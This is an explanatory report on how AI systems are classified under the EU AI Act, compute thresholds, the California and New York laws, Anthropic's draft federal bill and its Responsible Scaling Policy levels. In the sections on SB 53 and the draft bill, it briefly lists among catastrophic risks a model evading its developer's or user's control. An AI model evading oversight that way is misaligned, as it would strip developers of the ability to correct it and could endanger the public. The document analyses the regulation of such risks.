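The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the Act's approach to a February 2020 white paper, in which the Commission judged an application's risk by its sector and intended use. Public debate in the preceding years had centred on software such as COMPAS, which US courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. COMPAS had a single use, which made clear what was at stake for defendants.

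OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, between the white paper and the proposal. It could summarise, translate, classify and answer questions, and it had no particular intended purpose. The Commission kept its approach anyway. Boine and Rolnick attribute this to path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions shaped the law even after the technology had changed.

Under the proposal, a model offered without a specific intended use was not covered by the high-risk list, so its provider had no high-risk duties. If another company built a hiring tool on the model, that company became the provider of a high-risk system and was responsible for the training data and accuracy of a model it had not built and might be unable to inspect.

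The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, was working on the gap by June 2022. That month France, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft with new articles on general-purpose systems. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers recognised the gap later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The Council's exclusion clause

The French draft would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could end up in high-risk uses. Its Article 4c would have exempted a provider that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. Under the article's second paragraph, the exemption would not apply if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that people might misuse the system.

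OpenAI responded in a white paper it sent to EU officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 "by itself" was not a high-risk system but had capabilities that customers could use in high-risk ways. The company sold access to GPT-3 over the internet, which let it review customers and stop repeated abuse. It said it would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one who used it to suggest wording for job postings that a person would review.

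OpenAI believed that it already qualified for the exemption in Article 4c. It objected to the article's second paragraph because a provider that studied how people might misuse its model would acquire the "sufficient reasons" that disqualify it, and would therefore be worse off than one that never looked. OpenAI proposed replacing the paragraph with three conditions: the provider excludes high-risk uses, periodically assesses the possibility of misuse, and takes reasonable measures against it.

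This point about incentives was sound, because a safety law should not reward ignorance of misuse. But OpenAI's version would have let a provider keep its exemption even if it knew that some customers were using the model for high-risk purposes, as long as its countermeasures were reasonable. The argument that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself also applies to any model, however capable, and a law that classifies only uses will never assign a class to a model with no stated use.

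OpenAI also opposed an amendment in a European Parliament committee report from April 2022. The amendment would have added to Annex III any system that generates text people could mistake for human writing, in effect placing a capability on a list of uses. OpenAI warned that this could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E inherently high-risk, because both could theoretically produce such content. It wanted legislators to rely on transparency duties instead.

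Researchers and campaigners also opposed the exclusion clause. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, published a policy brief, supported by dozens of experts, arguing that a standard legal disclaimer should not release the original developer from responsibility. Responsibility would otherwise fall on the companies that build products on the model, which often lack the resources and access to fix its faults. Boine and Rolnick objected more broadly that a law built entirely around end uses could not easily accommodate models without an intended purpose, and that the late additions fit the law poorly.

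Both sides had a point, because only the developer can change the model or its training data, while the company selling the hiring tool knows who the applicants are and what happens to those with low scores. A rule that puts all the duties on one of them makes no use of what the other knows.

The Council kept the exclusion clause, Article 4c, in its December 2022 negotiating position, but the final Act does not contain it. Legislators instead gave general-purpose models their own chapter, including a separate class for models with systemic risk, and left Annex III as a list of uses. A provider's written exclusions still matter because they help define the intended purpose.

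### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The final Act also lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its purpose is on the list. Under Article 6(3), the provider may do this if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
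- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files or looking up the relevant law.

The reasoning behind all four is that such a system does not materially influence a decision about someone. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, health or reliability. Nor does it apply to systems that are high-risk through the product-safety route.

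Under the European Commission's reading of Article 6(3), a provider claiming the exemption only has to determine whether one of the article's conditions applies. The provider does not separately assess whether the system poses a significant risk. This makes the exemption easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a program only files visa applications or also labels some documents "less useful", but would find it much harder to verify an estimate of harm.

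The job postings in OpenAI's white paper show how fine the distinctions are. The Commission considers a system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications supplied by a recruiter. This system can fall within the employment entry, but it is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the system works out which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. A recruiter using the same program could move from the first case to the second by leaving the qualifications out of the prompt.

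A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. The document must describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for the exemption applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give the document to the authorities on request. The other high-risk duties then do not apply to the provider or the deployer.

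Providers cannot gain the exemption by dividing a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. If one module extracts skills from CVs, a second compares them with the vacancy and a third sorts the results, the Commission assesses the three together. It applies the same rule to AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions. A part can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not feed into the decision.

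### One model and three users

Suppose a developer offers a general chatbot to the public. A software company pays for access to the underlying model and uses it to build and sell a product that scores job applicants. An employer with an ordinary subscription to the chatbot gives it 200 CVs and asks for the best ten.

The software company's product is clearly high-risk. It evaluates candidates, which is a listed use, and its scores influence who gets an interview. The company cannot use the exemption, even though recruiters can overrule the scores. As the provider, it must meet the full set of duties, even though another company trained the model.

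Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that then remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If the chatbot's developer has properly excluded hiring, an employer who uses the chatbot to rank applicants has arguably changed its purpose. The employer would then have to meet the same requirements for risk management, documentation and conformity assessment as a company selling screening software.

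A chatbot's class depends on how its developer describes it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A chatbot advertised for any office task would therefore be high-risk even before an employer used it.

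| Situation | High-risk? | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot whose developer consistently excludes all listed uses | No | No high-risk duties apply |
| Chatbot advertised for every kind of work | Yes | The chatbot's developer |
| Applicant-scoring product built on the same model | Yes | The software company |
| Chatbot from the first row, which an employer uses to rank applicants | Yes | The employer |

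An employer who ranks applicants with the chatbot in the second row seems not to take on the provider's duties. Article 25's provision on changing a system's purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so this employer would be an ordinary deployer. Two employers could type the same request into the same model and have very different duties because of how the developer advertised it.

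Article 25 also requires the original provider to give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in the last row of the table may therefore have to document a model without any right to its developer's documents. Critics of the Council's exclusion clause, since dropped, had feared a similar outcome.

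It is still unclear how much someone has to do to change a system's purpose. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that a user who directs a general tool to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties. On that reading, a company could become a provider because one personnel officer used a chatbot for a high-risk purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

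According to the Commission, the high-risk list's employment entry does not cover a tool that helps candidates adapt their CVs to a vacancy, because the candidate controls it, not the employer. Classification by use works well in this case, because the same chatbot is equally capable whoever uses it, but only the employer can use it to reject someone.

### When the provider writes the statement of use

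A class based on intended use is reliable only if the stated use resembles what people do with the system. Providers have a reason to state the use narrowly, since excluding high-risk uses takes a few lines and a conformity assessment may take months. Boeing employees had a similar reason to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function.

Under the Commission's draft, providers cannot exclude a high-risk use through their terms of service if their examples or marketing promote it. Any limits must be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials. DLA Piper describes the result as an effective presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or decisions in public administration, and they would have to stop doing so to avoid the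 high-risk class.

But the presumption also brings back part of the problem with worst-case classification. If a broadly marketed chatbot is high-risk because some listed use is feasible and foreseeable, its most sensitive listed use determines its class. Almost any competent chatbot can rank job applicants, so a weak one and a strong one would both be high-risk if their providers marketed them in the same way. The class would then depend on marketing, and a regulator could learn little from it about the models.

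A provider could also comply fully without reducing the danger. Suppose the chatbot's developer removes every mention of hiring from its website and forbids that use throughout its documents. The chatbot is no longer classed as high-risk, but it can still rank applicants just as well, and some employers will still ask it to. The duties then fall on those employers, who may not know that they have them. Technical limits, such as having the chatbot refuse to score CVs, would give better evidence of the intended use than a written ban, but the draft mentions only how the provider describes and presents the system.

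According to DLA Piper, the Commission's treatment of recruitment software moves somewhat towards classification by actual use, looking at how a tool affects people in practice, whatever its stated purpose. However, the Commission's general principle is that intended purpose is the only relevant factor in deciding whether a system falls under Annex III. It considers the system's influence on decisions mainly when a provider claims an exemption. A court may eventually have to settle which approach prevails, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

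Authorities can reassess a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk and order the provider to comply. If they find that the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules, they can also impose a fine. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The public database helps authorities find systems that claim the exemption in Article 6(3). It is less useful for finding a chatbot whose developer excludes every listed use, because that developer has no exemption to claim and nothing to register.

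Classification by intended use also leaves out deliberate misuse. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so a provider that honestly describes its model as a programming assistant does not have to count attacks on a power grid when it classifies the model. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse in their risk management only after a system's intended purpose has made it high-risk. The Act addresses catastrophic misuse mainly through its class for models with systemic risk, and Annex III was never meant as a scale for it.

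Even a provider that wants to follow the rules may struggle to apply them. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft Act. Its assessors, who were trained and had no product to sell, rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere between 18% and 58%. The systems were not a random sample of European AI, and the institute assessed them before legislators had settled the final text, so these figures do not measure uncertainty under today's law.

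### The rules in December 2026

The Annex III duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

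One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, so the standards would turn general duties into specific tests. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Until they finish, a provider can know that its system is high-risk but not exactly what evidence of compliance will be enough.

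The Commission's guidelines on classification are also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, and the Commission published the draft on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and says it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The presumption about broadly marketed systems is in this draft, so the Commission could still change it.

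The postponement gives providers more time but leaves classification by intended purpose unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for this, arguing that its changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who think it lets too many systems avoid the high-risk class could also complain that the Omnibus left their problem unsolved.

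The Commission must review Annex III every year, and it can add uses without a new law if they meet conditions set out in the Act. It can therefore update the list as new products appear, but each addition must name a use. It can also change the conditions for the exemption. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will mostly not have to comply unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

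## EU and US statutes: classification by training compute and size of harm

The EU's AI Act classifies some general-purpose models as carrying "systemic risk", separately from its list of high-risk uses. The usual test is how much computation the developer used to train the model. Laws in California and New York also set a compute threshold, and they specify the size of harm, in casualties and dollars, that developers must guard against.

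An inspector can check training compute more easily than a statement of intended purpose, and a developer cannot change the compute figure by rewriting its marketing. But compute is only loosely related to how much harm a model could do.

### The EU's systemic-risk class

A general-purpose model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication). The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still had this figure after the Digital Omnibus of July 2026.

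The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a less advanced model may pose systemic risks through its reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out tasks. Some of the criteria therefore concern how the model is deployed.

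The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the premise of the Act's recitals is that providers know they will cross the threshold before training ends, because they have to reserve the computers in advance.

With its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must prove this, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. Under the Commission's guidelines, the argument must be based on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment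 after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

Providers in the class must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers, which include obtaining access to a model for testing and imposing fines as high as those for breaching the high-risk duties.

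The class has no levels within it. The Georgetown research centre CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as members. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and a far more capable model released in 2026 falls into the same class.

### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer runs each token through the model and uses each parameter about once. It multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards from the model's error to find out how to adjust the parameters. This takes about four operations per parameter, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its parameters. The usual estimate is therefore:

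training compute ≈ (2 + 4) × parameters × tokens = 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture-of-experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

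6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Llama 3.1 405B is at nearly four times the EU threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is at a third of it. Someone who mistakenly counted all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and put the model in the class. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, also describes a method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. An inspector can use it to check the first estimate.

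In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training computation. The presumption therefore covered Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, which was about as capable, although ordinary benchmarks do not measure dangerous abilities. The Commission could still have designated DeepSeek-V3 under Annex XIII, but it would first have had to notice the model and justify including it, whereas Llama's provider had to justify leaving the class.

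### Newer training methods

When legislators chose the threshold, most of a model's ability came from pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Erben and colleagues find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has since weakened. Some models now do much better if they work through a problem at length before answering, and this computation happens after training. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and they update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one.

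In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and the amount of compute counted depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that Llama 3.1 405B generated. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter.

| What the developer counts | Running total | In the class? |
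|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the large model's work in writing the text | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the large model's own training | 4.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

A recital to the Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic data in the training total, which covers the second row. The third row is less clear. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the techniques that make "cumulative compute" hard to measure. They suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to the model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

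*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats distillation as one of several ways a capable model could escape a compute threshold. A developer could also fine-tune or enlarge an existing model, or let a model use more computation when it answers.

The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model can then be trained with less computation. But as the leading developers use more computation, a fixed threshold covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. Raising it would remove some models from the class without making them safer, whereas in ISO 26262 a fatal fault stays S3 however dangerous other cars become.

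### Support for the compute threshold and objections to it

Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure before a model's release. Developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Training with more compute also costs more, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, from the research organisation GovAI, also argues that compute is the most suitable way to pick out models for further scrutiny.

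Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, without trying to make it track a fixed level of capability. On that reading, a model's class depends on how it ranks against other models. The regulator can use the class to decide which models to examine first, but the class would contain the same number of models even if every developer's models became ten times more dangerous.

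*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, argues that compute is a poor guide to capability, and that capability is only one of the factors that determine risk. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises the use of a single number in a law that otherwise tries not to favour any technology. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces, sets a demanding standard by calling for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk.

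*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure "for now" but asks for an optional test based on capabilities. It concedes that benchmarks become outdated quickly and have not been standardised. Because the test would be optional, developers could use it when it gave their model a lower class and rely on compute otherwise.

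Outsiders cannot easily tell how often providers contest the presumption. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, but Article 52 does not require it to publish a provider's arguments or its own reply. A compute figure below the threshold does not prove that the provider was avoiding classification. DeepSeek had reasons to limit its compute that were unrelated to European law, including US restrictions on the chips it could buy.

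### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

A provider in the systemic-risk class can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that it meets its duties. The code requires each provider that uses it to write a safety framework with its own "systemic risk tiers". For each risk, such as help with biological weapons, the provider defines tiers by what a model can do, and may also use other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.

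The provider then describes the safeguards that each tier requires and forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Before release, it estimates the probability and severity of each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards.

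The requirement to include a tier that has not yet been reached always leaves room on a provider's scale for a more dangerous model, whereas worst-case classification leaves none. But a provider can meet the requirement by adding a tier far beyond anything it expects to build soon.

Each provider writes its own tiers, so tiers from different providers may not be comparable. Suppose one company's scale for biology has three tiers: explaining textbook material, helping a trained biologist repair a failed experiment, and guiding a beginner through the whole process. Another company's scale has only two, divided by whether the model can guide a beginner. A model that can help the trained biologist but can't guide a beginner is in the middle tier at the first company and the bottom tier at the second. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives each provider's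 full framework and can question it, but the Code has no common scale for comparing them.

A provider has fewer duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already met the Code's criteria. For example, it does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the new model to study the risk on which the two models were compared. It may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The provider must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

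This relief saves effort when a new model is a smaller or slightly revised version of an old one. It also gives the provider a reason to stress the similarities between the two, as Boeing employees did with MCAS and Speed Trim.

Another exemption is based on a form of marginal risk. A provider does not have to follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Each time someone releases a stronger downloadable model, the exemption can cover more of the providers' models.

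### Harm thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its fuller duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must deal with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of these outcomes in a single incident:

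- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

Under the law, the harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same answer. This baseline is firmer than the one in the EU Code's exemption for security measures.

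New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher casualty threshold than California's law. The bill set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before signing it in December 2025, the governor and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the threshold of 50 casualties.

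| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of developer | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | Over 10^25 | None | No figure |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26, costing over $100 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | 100 casualties or $1 billion |
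| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. Those harms include violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and damage to the environment, which are hard to measure in casualties.

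In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, praised the law's focus on large companies and its exemptions for start-ups, which it considered less likely to build powerful models. That may be true on average, but a company's revenue does not affect how dangerous a particular model is. A revenue threshold mainly identifies the companies that can afford to produce the evidence. If a company earning $600 million and a company earning $400 million train identical models, only the first has the fuller duties.

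*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the state checks what they report. A rough definition of catastrophe may be enough for generating evidence, but it is less suitable for deciding how much proof of safety each model needs.

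### Why one harm threshold makes two classes

A single threshold divides outcomes into those above it and those below it. The rule in SB 53 can be written as:

catastrophic if casualties > 50 or damage > $1 billion; otherwise not catastrophic

The following invented incidents all have a cause that the law covers:

| Incident | Deaths and serious injuries | Damage | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
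| Cyberattack shuts down a hospital | 20 | $50 million | No |
| Cyberattack destroys equipment at several factories | 0 | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Chemical attack on a railway station | 60 | $5 million | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | 5 million | Over $1 trillion | Yes |

The station attack and the pandemic are in the same class, although the pandemic has more than 80,000 times as many victims. The hospital attack is in the lower class, along with incidents that hurt nobody. Because the legal threshold applies to each incident separately, 1,000 attacks with one death each would also stay below it.

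Aviation regulators set a different standard of proof for each severity class, but a law with one threshold can set only one. A standard suited to a pandemic would be excessive for a hazard that might injure 60 people, while one suited to the smaller hazard would be far too weak for a pandemic.

The threshold also requires more precision than forecasters have. Nobody can reliably predict whether a future cyberattack would cause 40 casualties or 60, but a developer's duties can depend on the difference. The exact threshold hardly matters for pandemics, since a serious one would exceed either 50 or 5,000 casualties.

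Lawmakers can also grade developers rather than hazards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, has several tiers of developer but only one definition of catastrophic risk, which again starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, and takes on additional duties.

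*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill's strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risk, but developers must also report some less serious events. These reporting duties make the division into two classes less sharp, because regulators learn about smaller harms even if they can do little about them.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's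 controls.

Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

California's SB 53 uses the harm threshold to define which risks a developer must plan for, but the draft would use it to limit when the government can stop a model. A high threshold would therefore put the public at greater risk under the draft than under SB 53. The word "imminent" narrows the power further, because a model capable of a massacre would not meet the test if nobody could show that an attack was close.

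*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim also criticises the draft for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

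Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. He said the threshold would not remove a developer's liability or the government's other powers to protect the public, but agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the complaints valid and sees the existing figures as a compromise between industry, which wanted them higher, and people worried about AI, who wanted them lower. He thinks that compromise is out of date because recent incidents have shifted the balance of power.

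Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A lower casualty threshold would let the government act against more hazards, but there would still be only two classes.

The draft developed from a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that builds powerful models before it has much revenue. Anthropic expects the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

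## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels: classification by capability under doubt

Anthropic grades its Claude models by what they can do under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties dangerous abilities to the safeguards a model must have. It published the first version in September 2023, before any other developer had such a policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on GovAI's website, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar policies.

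A capability grade depends on tests of whether a model has the ability in question, rather than on a provider's marketing or a count of arithmetic operations. In May 2025, Anthropic could not determine this from its tests of Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, but applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Over the next year, the tests became even less informative, and Anthropic rewrote most of the scale.

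### The levels of 2023

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories:

| Level | Models in it |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond what a search engine gives |
| ASL-3 | Much higher risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines or textbooks, or a low level of autonomy |
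| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined |

Anthropic's scale partly measures marginal risk, because it compares AI systems with search engines and textbooks. This comparison also keeps a shop's chatbot out of the upper levels, which a worst-case rule cannot do.

Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain ability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

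In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it only for safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Separate capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed, so one dangerous ability no longer moved the whole model up a level for every purpose.

The same revision dropped the rule that a model moved up a level when it passed the fixed list of tests. Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A model could therefore move up because the company had failed to show that it belonged at a lower level.

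### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

A model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

Anthropic ran a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders then scored the plans. Anthropic described the trial in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests.

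| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 |

Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans. But the groups were small, and someone with a good plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Anthropic also had to judge how much better the written plans would have to be to count as "significant" help in practice.

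Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model was over the threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. The company said it had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. OpenAI has since used similar "cannot rule out" reasoning for its own models.

### What precaution costs and what it buys

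Precautionary classification means placing a model in a higher class because the developer cannot rule out that it belongs there. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, H the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if:

p × H > C

If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm from a model that is over the threshold, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is over it exceeds 2.5%. A developer that waited until it was nearly certain would leave the public unprotected at most of the probabilities that justify the safeguards.

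The burden in this case was manageable. ASL-3 required stronger protection against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Classifiers use extra computation and can obstruct legitimate biologists, which is partly why Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass them. The company says it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

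The same reasoning may be impractical at higher safety levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes its strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". If a developer cannot rule out that its model has reached a threshold requiring this level, precaution would require the developer to stop.

Precautionary classification has also turned out to be a weak argument for asking other companies to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to show governments and competitors, but it could say only that it was unable to rule out that a model had crossed one.

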